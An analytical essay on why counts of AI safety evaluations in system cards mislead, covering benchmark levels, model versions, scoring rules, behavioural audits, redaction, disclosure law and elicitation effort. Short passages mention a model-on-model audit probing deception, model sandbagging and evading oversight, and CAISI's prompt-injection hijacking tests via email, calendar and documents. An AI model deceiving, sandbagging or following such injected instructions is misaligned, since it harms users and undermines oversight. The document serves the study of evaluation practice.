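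A claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" then becomes a path with five levels: the MATH family, the composite published by Artificial Analysis, the benchmark MATH-500, the split for advanced mathematics, and accuracy as the metric. Someone counting evaluations could count at any of them. The Artificial Analysis composite counts as one item at its own level and 15 at the level below.

Applying the scheme to Opus 4 requires some judgement. Anthropic's cyber suite looks like a composite, and Cybench is clearly a benchmark. The web challenges could be a small benchmark or a split of a larger one. If the five categories are splits, the seven named tests make up only three benchmarks: the capture-the-flag set, the ranges and Cybench. The totals of 61 and 150 challenges are counts of single tasks, a finer level than any in the scheme.

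Reuel and colleagues used the scheme to organise about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models. The results come from 635 benchmarks in 62 families, or roughly ten benchmarks per family. A reader who counted families in one domain and benchmarks in another could be wrong by a factor of ten, more than the factor of 2 that the first section allowed for each correction. A single benchmark can also produce thousands of results. MMLU-Pro has 5,079 from eight organisations, covering 401 models.

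Organisations rarely describe their tests fully enough for a reader to correct for the choice of level. Half of the benchmarks in the collection had 10.7% or less of the documentation that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Of 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. The setting most often missing was the maximum length of the model's answer, followed by the temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. For tests in which the model acts through tools, the evaluation's plan and limits were always missing.

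On 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average.

Evaluations are harder to count when reports omit the test settings, because readers can't tell whether two results came from one run or two. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%. A gap that wide suggests they tested the model in different ways, which would make these separate evaluations. If two organisations publish the same score, one may have repeated the test or copied the other's figure.

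The collection contains only what contributors and automated tools have gathered, and it over-represents English-language tests and leading models. Reuel and colleagues say it is not a census. Their software also has to match names, since one organisation may write "gpt-4" where another writes "gpt-4-0613". Matching errors can merge two benchmarks or split one in two, so the figure of 635 benchmarks depends partly on the matching rules.

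Even a careful count at one level can mislead if readers take it as a measure of effort. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and counted each as one. They found that 170 tested for familiar risks with predetermined triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful prompts, and 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers understood less well. These counts are useful for describing the range of tests available, but they don't establish that 81% of the work went into familiar risks, because a program that keeps generating new attacks may take much longer to build and run than a list of prompts.

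### Versions, snapshots and scoring rules

A company can run one set of questions on several versions of a model. Tests for dangerous knowledge often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer without refusing, because a refusal would hide whether the model could give the information. The company may then repeat the test on the version it plans to release, with all the safeguards in place.

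Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should report results both with and without safeguards. They found that OpenAI had done so for its model o1, while Anthropic had reported only results without safeguards for Claude 3 and 3.5, and Google only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. They also tested four released models on chemistry questions from a public dataset, and on the same questions rewritten as requests that someone building a weapon might make. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%.

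Listing the two results as two evaluations is reasonable because they answer different questions. OpenAI reported both under one heading in the o3 card. On long written questions about biological threats, the helpful-only version scored above 20% in every category, while the versions intended for release refused every question about operational planning. The second run needs more computing and grading but reuses existing questions, so the effort lies somewhere between one evaluation and two.

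Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists tests of model versions without safeguards for Anthropic and OpenAI, while the entries for Google and Meta are "None mentioned". Counting each version separately would therefore raise the totals only for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Snapshots, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of development, raise the same problem. OpenAI ran its automated tests throughout the training of o3 and again on the candidates for release, but the card describes each test once. Google's table has separate columns for the March and May versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google repeated only the 48-challenge cyber set on the May version and used the March results for everything else. If each version counts separately, Google's total rises from 150 challenges to 198. Anthropic reported two models, Opus 4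 and Sonnet 4, in one card. It ran six of its seven named cyber tests on both models and the ranges on only one, which produced 13 sets of results.

A developer can add entries with little extra work by scoring the same attempts under more than one rule. Pass@1 is the share of single attempts that succeed. Under pass@12, a model solves a task if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds, and under consensus@32, its answer is the most common one in 32 attempts. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI reported pass@12 for hacking, mostly pass@1 for AI research, and consensus@32 for multiple-choice biology questions. OpenAI made 16 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, so it could have calculated both pass@1 and pass@12 from them and published twice as many results without running the model again.

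These choices multiply. A company that tests two versions of a model at three stages of training and applies two scoring rules gets 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 results from one set of questions. It wrote the questions once and ran them six times. A card could fairly list this as one evaluation, two, six or twelve.

### Automated behavioural audits

Misalignment testing has an even wider range of possible counts, because much of it consists of computer-generated conversations. In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model, the auditor, tests another. A person writes the auditor a short instruction, such as to play a manager who wants the tested model to hide an accounting error. The auditor fills in the details, plays the manager, simulates any tools the tested model tries to use, and continues the conversation for many turns. Another AI model or a person then reads the transcript and scores the tested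 model for traits such as deception. The auditor makes different choices each time, so one instruction can produce many different conversations.

Suppose a team writes 50 instructions, runs each one 20 times, and scores every transcript for 10 traits. The team has carried out one audit with 50 scenarios, 1,000 conversations and 10,000 scores, and a card could report any of those four numbers as the number of evaluations. Running each instruction 200 times instead would produce 10,000 conversations and take ten times the computing, but hardly any more of the team's time unless people read the extra transcripts. The number of instructions is probably a better guide to the team's effort than the number of conversations, though it still leaves out the work of building the auditor.

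Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, an addendum to the Opus 4 card, covers the audit under a single heading, which starts on page 9, and the next subject starts on page 11. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic organised the alignment chapter both by behaviour and by assessment. One part has ten main headings for behaviour, including sandbagging, susceptibility to jailbreaks and subtle sabotage. The other describes three major assessments: the automated audits, an exercise in which staff across the company tested the model, and a review of its behaviour during training. The Future of Life Institute listed 14 subjects for the same chapter.

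The choice between these lists changes how much of the testing appears to concern misalignment. For Opus 4, the institute named 17 misuse tests, of which ten were biological and chemical and seven were cyber. Misalignment's share of the evaluations is 15% if the reader counts three for it, 37% if ten and 45% if 14. Its share of the pages was 57%, as the previous section showed. Counting every audit conversation would bring its share of the evaluations close to 100%, unless the reader also counted every attempt at every hacking challenge.

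None of these counts is obviously wrong, but the three assessments are closest to what the first section called an evaluation, since each is a separate piece of work. The ten headings describe findings, and one audit could contribute to several of them. Ten findings on misalignment and 17 tests for misuse are therefore counts of different things.

Google's card has the same problem on a smaller scale. The institute counted 12 deceptive alignment tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5 of whether it could evade oversight and 7 of whether it understood its own situation. Google's results table lists 16 challenges, 5 of the first kind and 11 of the second. The institute might have grouped some challenges that the table lists separately.

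### The effort behind one entry

Within one chapter of a card, entries that look alike can represent very different amounts of work. These five come from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 on AI research and hacking:

| Entry | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Data deduplication | Ran one public programming task 46 times |
| Hard programming problems | Ran 42 problems and averaged the results of 10 runs |
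| AI research suite 1 | Ran six kinds of research task, most with solutions by experts for comparison |
| Survey of staff | Asked four researchers, who each spent over two hours trying the model on their own work |
| Attacks on networks | Ran the model with special attack software on three simulated networks |

Anthropic did not have to write the deduplication task, because METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI models, had already written and published it. The staff survey took its participants a little over eight hours in total, plus the time spent preparing questions and reading their notes. The research suite required experts to solve problems that might each take days. The card has one heading for the whole suite and six more for the tasks inside it, which also makes it hard to count evaluations by heading.

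The range becomes much wider when an evaluation needs human participants. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised laboratory trial that tested whether access to AI models helped 153 novices do biological laboratory work. Of the 77 participants with access, 4 (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The main result fits in one sentence, and a system card could report the whole trial as one entry.

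One of OpenAI's biology tests for o3 is also one entry. It consists of 350 multiple-choice questions from SecureBio about problems in virology experiments. A program can put the questions to the model and mark the answers without anyone entering a laboratory. In a trial like that of Hong and colleagues, with 153 participants, one 40-hour week in the laboratory would take 6,120 hours of the participants' time, not counting the people who supervise them, prepare materials and judge the results.

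If the trial took several thousand hours and the question set took ten, a count that treats them as equal would misstate the testing effort even after any plausible adjustment for headings or publication rates.

### Building a test and running it again

Some question sets take a lot of work to write. OpenAI developed long-answer questions on biological threats with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy with experience of dangerous pathogens, and adjusted the marking after an expert had checked it. For another test, OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols so that the model had to explain what had gone wrong, then had 19 scientists with doctorates answer them for comparison. Most of this work happens only once, because the questions, the marking guide and the scientists' scores can be reused for the next model.

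The cost of a test therefore has two parts. Let B be the hours needed to build it and m the hours needed to run it on one model. If the company uses it on k models, the average cost per model is

**B/k + m**

Suppose a question set takes 1,000 hours to build and 10 hours to run on each model. Evaluating the first model takes 1,010 hours and evaluating the fifth takes 10, and the average over all five is 210. The cards for all five models would list the evaluation the same way. A reader who applied the first model's figure to the fifth would overstate the effort on the fifth by a factor of about 100.

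Repeating a human trial saves much less work. The organisers can reuse the design and the laboratory procedures, but they need new participants because those who finished the first trial are no longer novices. Suppose the trial takes 500 hours to design and 6,000 to run. It then takes 6.4 times as many hours as the question set for the first model, and 600 times as many for the fifth. Each test is still one entry on both models' cards, so the number of entries misstates the hours more on the later card.

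Sometimes a company uses a test that another organisation built. Anthropic used METR's deduplication task and the public Cybench challenges, and Google tested AI research ability with RE-Bench, which outside researchers had published. These tests look the same in a list as tests that the company spent months developing. Whether to count the hours outsiders spent building them depends on whether the question is about all the work that went into testing AI models or only the company's own effort.

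Running an old test again still takes some work. Anthropic left out one of the 40 Cybench challenges because of problems with infrastructure and time. On Anthropic's second suite of AI research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.440. Anthropic was still looking for the cause, but noted that it had mainly tuned the prompts and settings for the older model. Tuning them for the new one would have added to m, by an amount that depends on how hard the testers try to bring out a model's full ability.

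Tests can also stop being useful as models improve. Opus 4 passed the threshold on the deduplication task in 15 of 46 attempts, which exceeded Anthropic's 20% limit, and the company concluded that the test could no longer rule out the ability in question. Building a replacement incurs B again. This expense can influence which tests a company chooses. Anthropic said it tried the staff survey partly because a representative set of research tasks might cost more than observing how the model affected its own researchers.

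A rise in entries from one card to the next could mean that a company built several new tests, or that it reran all its old ones over a few days. An old benchmark might disappear from the list in the year the company spends the most hours on testing, because the staff are busy building its replacement.

### Counting the same list over time

One reply is that counts can track change even if they don't measure hours. A reader could fix a list of tests and the rules for counting them, then check each new card against the list. A test keeps the same weight in the count if its number of tasks, the versions of the model and the scoring rule stay the same. Any bias in the list affects every year equally, so it would matter less for the trend than for a single total.

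For Opus 4, Anthropic listed five tests of AI research ability and seven of hacking. The contents list of the Opus 4.5 card, published six months later, includes ten of those 12: four on AI research and six on hacking. The deduplication task and the attacks on networks with special software are missing. Someone checking the cards against a fixed list of tests would notice both omissions and could look for the reasons. An obvious reason for dropping the deduplication task is that Anthropic had already declared it worn out.

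The section numbers alone don't show that the number of hacking tests fell from seven in the Opus 4 card to six in the later card. The last test is numbered 7.4.7 in both, but the Opus 4 card uses the number 7.4.3 twice.

The Opus 4.1 card, which came between them, shows why counting headings is misleading. It replaced the separate cyber headings with one summary of the results, so a count of headings would go from seven to one and then back up to six. Anthropic's effort on cyber testing is very unlikely to have followed that path, since the Opus 4.1 card was a short addendum. A reader using a fixed list of tests would have to look for each one in the text and mark as unknown any that the card doesn't mention, instead of assuming that Anthropic had skipped them.

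A fixed list works best for detecting cutbacks. If a company stops running half of the listed tests, and the tests were still informative, readers have good reason to ask what happened. The list is much worse at detecting growth, because it leaves out new tests. A list based on the Opus 4 card would have missed the white-box investigation that took up 26 pages of the Sonnet 4.5 card a few months later. This omission affects counts of misalignment testing more than counts of hacking testing whenever companies are inventing new methods for misalignment and repeating established tests for hacking. Keeping a separate count of new tests would reduce the problem, but the two counts should not be added together, because a new test usually includes the work of building it.

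## Testing that the public record leaves out

Page counts and test counts both leave out work that a developer hasn't published. Sometimes a developer describes a test but cuts some of the details, which lowers the page count but not the test count. Sometimes it runs a test and publishes nothing about it, which lowers both counts because it lowers r, the publication rate in the first section's formula.

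### Details that developers withhold

Redaction, the removal of details before publication, is easiest to justify in biology and chemistry. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and gives examples of details too dangerous to publish: how to acquire chemical or biological weapons, how to carry out critical steps of an attack, and little-known facts about particular pathogens. A question in a weapons test may contain such details, and a good answer is even more likely to contain them. Developers therefore have a good reason to publish the score and withhold the questions.

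*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro with this standard. None of the three companies printed an example question. Anthropic described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of turning an agent into a weapon. Reed and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether these questions test factual knowledge or planning, or whether a good answer is a short summary or detailed technical advice. This also makes the effort hard to judge, because a biologist could probably write 33 factual questions in a few days, whereas 33 planning problems, each with a marking guide that other experts had checked, might take months.

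The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) marks one of the biological question sets used to test GPT-5 as "not published". The set, from Gryphon Scientific, covers troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people pick up in a laboratory. A count of tests still includes it because OpenAI named it, but outsiders can't look at the questions to estimate how long they took to write.

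The three companies also left out full details of their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Reed and colleagues suggest the companies may have done this because the details might help attackers or be commercially valuable. Elicitation can be a large part of the effort that goes into a test, and readers can't estimate it from the score alone.

Companies also leave out some details that would not be dangerous to publish. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some form of the same virology test. Google gave confidence intervals, which show how uncertain a score is, but not the scores of human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals. Neither kind of number would help anyone build a weapon. Reed and colleagues note that developers could fill some of the gaps by summarising a few details from a benchmark's original paper, so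 these omissions look more like differences in habit than secrecy.

The companies' reports omit a lot of detail about their tests. No test in Anthropic's report even partly met more than 11 of the 23 criteria that applied to it, and no test in Google's met more than 5 of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory protocols but only 8 of 22 for its long written questions on biological threats. These figures are from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They excluded human trials and red teaming, which the standard does not yet cover and which include some of the most expensive work.

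Developers probably redact less from accounts of hacking tests than from accounts of biological ones. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) remarks that topics that help only attackers are much harder to find in cybersecurity than in biology, so the company's hacking tests also measure skills that defenders need. Publishing an account of such a test does some good along with any harm, and the Cybench challenges, which both Anthropic and xAI used, are already public. Nuclear weapons are at the other extreme, because government bodies restrict the relevant information. A developer would probably need officials to help write a realistic test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge, and they would presumably have a say in what it could publish.

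### Redactions that show their size

McCaslin and colleagues developed their standard with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, covering, for example, the threat behind a test, how the testers built and graded it, and how human experts did on the same questions. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. A developer can leave out dangerous details without losing points if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes a statement from that body about them. A heavily redacted report can therefore score as well as a longer, complete one.

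The standard includes a sample of a redacted test item that requires the model to describe how to modify a pathogen. The name of the pathogen and the trait to be enhanced are blacked out. In the sample answer, bracketed notes mark the removal of four protocol steps totaling about 600 words and three containment procedures totaling about 450 words. A reader can tell that about 1,050 words, or roughly two pages, are missing without learning anything dangerous. If every developer marked its cuts this way, anyone counting pages could include the missing ones.

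Several of the criteria would also help a reader estimate effort, although McCaslin and colleagues designed them for another purpose. Under these criteria, developers should report the number of questions and runs, describe the graders, and explain how they recruited the experts whose scores they use for comparison. In one sample text, a test has 48 questions, each with an average of six laboratory steps to check for errors. From the total of 288 steps, a reader can learn much more about the work involved than from a single entry. None of the 28 criteria covers hours or money, though, and a developer that met all of them could still omit other tests it ran.

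### What the law lets developers leave out

California enacted SB 53, a law on the largest AI developers, on 29 September 2025. According to the law firm ZwillGen, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and whether outside evaluators took part. A system card can satisfy the requirement. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to Pandectes, which sells compliance software, they may also redact to comply with other laws, but they must publicly explain the character of each redaction and the reason for it, and keep the unredacted material.

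These rules should help readers notice when a developer has blacked out part of a document, but they help much less with tests that were never included. The law calls for a summary, and a developer that summarises ten tests in one paragraph has not redacted anything in the ordinary sense, so it would seem to have nothing to explain. The trade-secret exception is also broad enough to cover elicitation methods, and it applies to misalignment tests as well as to tests with weapons.

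Some assessments go to the state but not to the public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, notes that the office must set up a way to receive these assessments, and developers can submit the summaries confidentially. A company could spend months testing a model that only its own staff use, report the results as the law requires, and add nothing to a public count. Much of that work might concern misalignment, since a model with access to a company's internal systems could do damage without a criminal misusing it.

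The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the code's transparency chapter requires signatories to keep their documentation of a model up to date, store it for at least ten years, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The code recommends publishing the documentation but does not require it. A signatory could therefore comply fully with that chapter while sharing the documentation only with the AI Office and the companies that build on its model.

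Regulators may know much more than the public about how a company tests its models, but they don't necessarily know everything. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent auditors with access to confidential information, including staff interviews and records of how a company allocates its compute. The auditors would publish a summary or a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. An auditor with that access could measure the publication rate directly by comparing the tests a company ran with the tests it published.

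Such audits are not yet routine. Brundage and colleagues write that when developers let outsiders see confidential material, the developers usually do so under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Their paper sets out four levels of assurance, of which the first is the best of current practice and the top two are not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, so an auditor today would have to rely partly on the company's own list of its tests.

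### Whether redaction hides only misuse testing

People who see many pages on misalignment and few on weapons often suspect redaction and assume that the full record would give misuse a larger share. This suspicion has some basis, because a detailed answer about a pathogen might give readers instructions for causing harm, while a transcript of a model lying to its user doesn't.

Besides danger, Reed and colleagues mention training contamination as a reason to withhold a test. Developers train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so the next model may see a published question in training and answer it from memory. This concern applies to misalignment tests too, and it may be more serious there. A model that has read about a test of deception might recognise the scenario and behave well because it is a test, and the developer would then learn very little about how it behaves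 elsewhere. So a company has good reason to publish a few transcripts and withhold the rest, along with the instructions that produced them.

The effect on page counts depends on how much the company cuts from each subject. Suppose a card has 20 pages on misuse and 40 on misalignment. The table shows how many pages the company might have written before cutting anything. All the figures are invented.

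| What the company cut | Misuse pages written | Misalignment pages written | Misalignment pages per misuse page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| Half of the misuse text | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Half of both | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| A third of the misuse text and half of the misalignment text | 30 | 80 | 2.7 |

People usually have the second row in mind. In the third row the cuts cancel out, and in the fourth the published card understates misalignment's share of the full text. The fourth row is plausible because a company can describe a biological test in general terms without printing any questions, while a single automated audit can produce thousands of pages of transcripts. It is debatable whether those transcripts belong to the written record, but they are certainly evidence that a reader doesn't see.

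Published pages probably do understate biology and chemistry testing, as is usually suspected. Contamination and commercial secrecy are reasons to withhold details of both kinds of testing, but danger is an extra reason that mostly applies to misuse. The size of the effect is unknown because companies rarely give the length of what they removed. Redaction is a much weaker explanation for a low count of tests, because a redacted test still has an entry. To lower the count, a company would have to leave the test out altogether.

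### Grok 4 and the results that came later

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card or any other report on its safety. An adviser to the company said that it had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but people outside had no results to look at. The model card that followed is dated 20 August. Its tables have 15 rows of results, of which five concern harmful requests and hijacking, three concern tendencies such as deception, and seven concern persuasion and knowledge or skills that could help with weapons or hacking.

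Anyone counting xAI's published tests would have found none in July and 15 results a few weeks later. If the adviser was right, xAI had already done some of this work when the count was zero. It may have done some after the launch, since the card describes safeguards in place "as of this writing" and does not date the tests. Most of the tests were probably quick to run. xAI took them largely from public benchmarks, such as Cybench and a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. It also added its own material, including thousands of harmful requests in several languages and paired questions on political topics.

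The card also mentions testing that xAI did not report in full. The company says a third party tested the model's hacking ability and found it below the level of a human professional, but it gives no figures and does not describe the test. A count of results would leave this test out, although it may have taken more work than several of the benchmarks that would be counted.

Some misalignment results are also missing. xAI reports that deception and political bias fell sharply, and sycophancy fell too, when it added instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model reads before a user's message. To know this, its staff must have measured the model with and without the instructions, but the table gives only one figure for each behavior: 0.43 for dishonesty, 0.36 for political bias and 0.07 for sycophancy. Whichever version each figure describes, the result for the other is missing.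 Publishing it would have endangered nobody and revealed no test questions, so neither danger nor contamination explains the omission.

The tables also have dashes in place of six results for Grok 4 Web, the consumer version. xAI explains one of them, saying it did not try jailbreaks through the system prompt because users of that version cannot change it. It doesn't explain the other five, which cover two tests of the model acting through tools, two of hacking and one of persuasion. xAI may not have run those tests on this version, or it may have run them and left out the results, and the tables don't show which.

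Even a report with no dashes covers only the versions of a model that the developer chose to include. McCaslin and colleagues cite research on general capability benchmarks which found that companies sometimes tested several variants of a model and tuned them to particular benchmarks. The final reports presumably omitted the runs on discarded variants. McCaslin and colleagues worry that something similar could happen in safety testing, though they give no example.

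Meta's card for Llama 4 is incomplete in a different way. As the section on page counts described, Meta mentioned tests for weapons and hacking risks but gave no quantitative results. Counting those tests means taking Meta's word that they took place, since no outsider can check. But leaving them out treats Meta like a company that ran no tests, which is probably unfair if the tests were real.

### Safety results for 857 Chinese models

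In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, published the largest comparison of this kind. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It counted a release only if the developer had published a specific result for that model, on a subject such as harmful output, privacy, resistance to jailbreaks or dangerous capabilities. It did not count general claims that a developer had evaluated a model.

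SemiAnalysis found such results for 31 of the 857 releases, or 3.6%. Nine releases, or 1.1% of the total, had results available at or before launch. Results for the other 22 appeared later, as they did for Grok 4, so a reader who checked each model only on its release date would have missed 71% of the results that eventually appeared. The firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 releases. The remaining 13 presumably had some statement about safety but no result that met the definition.

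The figure of 3.6% describes publication, as Baptista, in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA*, a Reuters article, makes clear near the beginning. SemiAnalysis itself acknowledged that companies could have tested their models privately. The relation between the two is simple:

**share with published results = share tested × share of tested models with published results**

The left-hand side is 3.6%. The developers could have tested every model and published results for 3.6% of them, or tested only 3.6% and published every result. Anything in between is also possible, such as testing 36% of the models and publishing results for a tenth of those. Accepting the statements for the 13 extra releases would raise the minimum share tested from 3.6% to 5.1% (44 out of 857), but the maximum would still be 100%.

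SemiAnalysis's percentages also depend on how it counted releases. According to Arab48's Arabic-language article *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), the 857 releases comprised 741 product models and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis did not extend a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. Suppose one company releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a test of only the largest, while another releases a single size and publishes the same test. The first company would have published results for 12.5% of its releases and the second for 100%. SemiAnalysis warned against using its percentages to rank companies by safety because they name and divide their models differently.

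Its rule is still reasonable for readers who care about a particular model, because a smaller version may refuse fewer harmful requests than the one the company tested. But the rule makes the percentage a poor guide to effort, because a company's percentage can fall in a year when it does more testing if it also releases dozens of minor variants.

The Indian Express notes that SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published reports for some of their major models, but a fair comparison would include every minor version they released since 2021, and their percentages might be much lower than their reputations suggest. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities in all three of hacking, biology and loss of control. This is better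 evidence of a real difference in reporting, because it doesn't depend on counting variants and American companies had published such tests for several of their flagship models.

Differences in the law may partly explain differences in how much testing developers publish. SemiAnalysis reported that China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to run or publish risk assessments based on what a model can do. A Chinese developer would therefore have had less legal reason to test a model for dangerous capabilities, or to publish the results, than a large developer covered by SB 53.

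### Tests that other people run

Some testing is missing from a developer's documents because someone else did it. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, describes model testing by CAICT, a Chinese research institute that works with an industry alliance. In July 2025 the institute released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. It has found serious safety and security risks in Chinese models, but most of the results it reports are anonymised, so readers know the testing happened but can't tell which models those results belong to. The SemiAnalysis count could not include anonymised results because it required a named model.

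Governments test foreign models too. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI systems, tested whether hidden instructions could hijack GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, while it used tools. CAISI noted that Z.ai had reported no results on benchmarks of this kind. For each model it tested, CAISI took 31 publicly known attacks and aimed for four malicious outcomes through an email, a calendar event or a document. It picked the most effective attack for each of the 12 combinations of outcome and route on one set of scenarios, then measured success on another. If it tried every attack on every combination, it tested 31 × 12 = 372 pairings to choose the 12 that produced the published figure. Z.ai's own reporting includes none of this work, and CAISI's chart of the results leaves out most of it.

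Later tests by outsiders can also change what a developer's own result seems to mean. OpenAI tested o3 and its older model o1 on SecureBio's virology questions, asking them to select the one correct answer to each, and both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran both models on a harder version in which they had to identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published this after OpenAI had released o3's system card, so a count based on the card would miss the second, more informative test.

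As with borrowed tests, whether to count outside testers' work depends on whose effort the reader wants to measure. An estimate of the developer's own effort should still include any help the developer gave those testers, such as staff time, computing and special access, but the amount of help is seldom public.

### When silence means that nobody ran a test

The examples so far have mostly been of testing that took place but was hard to see. Some silent companies, though, probably aren't testing at all, and a reader who assumes that such companies usually test in private could credit them with work that never happened.

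When a domain has no entries (N = 0), the formula for effort can't distinguish between no effort being made (E = 0) and nothing being published (r = 0). If r is 0, calculating effort from the count means dividing zero by zero, so any amount of effort is consistent with the public record.

How much a reader should infer from the absence of published test results depends on how often developers publish the results they have. Suppose developers tested 50 of 100 models for a certain risk. If they published 90% of their results, 55 models would have no published results, the 50 untested ones and 5 tested ones, so only 9% of those models would have been tested. If they published 10%, 45 tested models would have no published results, and the share would be 47%. The absence of results is therefore strong evidence against testing when developers publish 90% of their results, but hardly changes the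 starting estimate of 50% when they publish 10%.

By this reasoning, the absence of a subject from one of Anthropic's long cards, or of misalignment tests from Meta's Llama 4 card, deserves more attention than a missing report from a developer that seldom publishes any. The companies behind most of the 813 silent releases in the SemiAnalysis study publish too little to support much of a conclusion about any single model.

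Companies' incentives are another reason to doubt that large amounts of good testing are hidden. A public benchmark score takes one line to report, and a company that found its model to be safe would usually want people to know. If it reports nothing, it more likely didn't run the test or didn't like the result. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. The argument is weaker for companies that publish very little about anything, and for results on weapons, which can be sensitive even when they are reassuring. Arab48 reports that DeepSeek says in a general document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks on its models. If that is true, it has run some tests without publicizing the results for each model.

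The Future of Life Institute, whose page ranges and lists of tests appear throughout the earlier sections, acknowledges the same difficulty in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It writes that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. The institute relies mainly on public information, cannot independently verify companies' claims, and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It tried to choose indicators on which public evidence could still show meaningful differences.

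The institute also sent nine companies a survey of 35 questions, some about outside testing before release. Of the five that replied, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ on risk assessment, Meta a D+ and Z.ai an F. Of the four that did not reply, xAI received a D− and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. These low grades may reflect little testing, or partly how little evidence the graders had. Z.ai's F shows that answering the survey was not enough for a good grade, but we can't infer from it what the other four would have disclosed.

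The index sometimes makes claims that go beyond its own caveats. It tells xAI that its evaluations have "gaping holes" and gives the lack of data on AI research ability as the example. Missing data would be a hole in the evaluations only if xAI had not run the tests. xAI may well not have run them, because the Grok 4 card covers many other subjects and xAI had already been criticised for releasing the model without a report, so it had strong reason to mention any tests it had done. But this is still an inference from what xAI disclosed, and it would be more accurate to call the missing data a hole in the reporting.

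A developer can remove the ambiguity with a sentence. In the Grok 4 card, xAI states that it does not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities. It explains that models are unlikely to learn much about these weapons because governments restrict the information, and that close monitoring makes the raw materials hard to obtain. Readers can disagree with that decision, but they know xAI itself did no testing in this area. The same card also contains five unexplained dashes, and readers can only guess how much testing xAI did for those.

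## Effort spent on getting a model to show what it can do

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill if the testers made little effort to draw that skill out. In a hacking test, for example, they may have given the model poor tools, stopped it too soon or used a version that refuses to hack. Removing these obstacles can take a lot of staff time or compute, but it usually adds nothing to a count of evaluations.

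### How testers bring out an ability

Testers usually begin with the prompt, the text that sets the task. They may rewrite the instructions several times or add solved examples for the model to follow. This uses very little compute, but someone has to read the model's failures and work out what went wrong.

They also need a program to run the model, often called a scaffold or harness. It carries out the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and provides tools such as a web browser. On long tasks it may have to summarise the earlier work, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Building the program is mostly engineering, so it again takes mainly staff time.

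The testers then decide how many attempts the model gets and how many tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word) it may use in each. Raising either limit may only require changing a number in a settings file, but it can multiply the compute used. Extra attempts help when success depends partly on luck. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task per attempt has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

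For dangerous subjects, the developer may train a helpful-only version of the model. This takes staff time and compute, though the developer can reuse that version in many tests.

Finally, the testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the task itself. Someone has to collect or write examples with correct answers, and the training runs need compute. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) separates methods that change only the model's input from those that change its weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Outside testers can change the input themselves, but for most commercial models they need the developer's help to change the weights.

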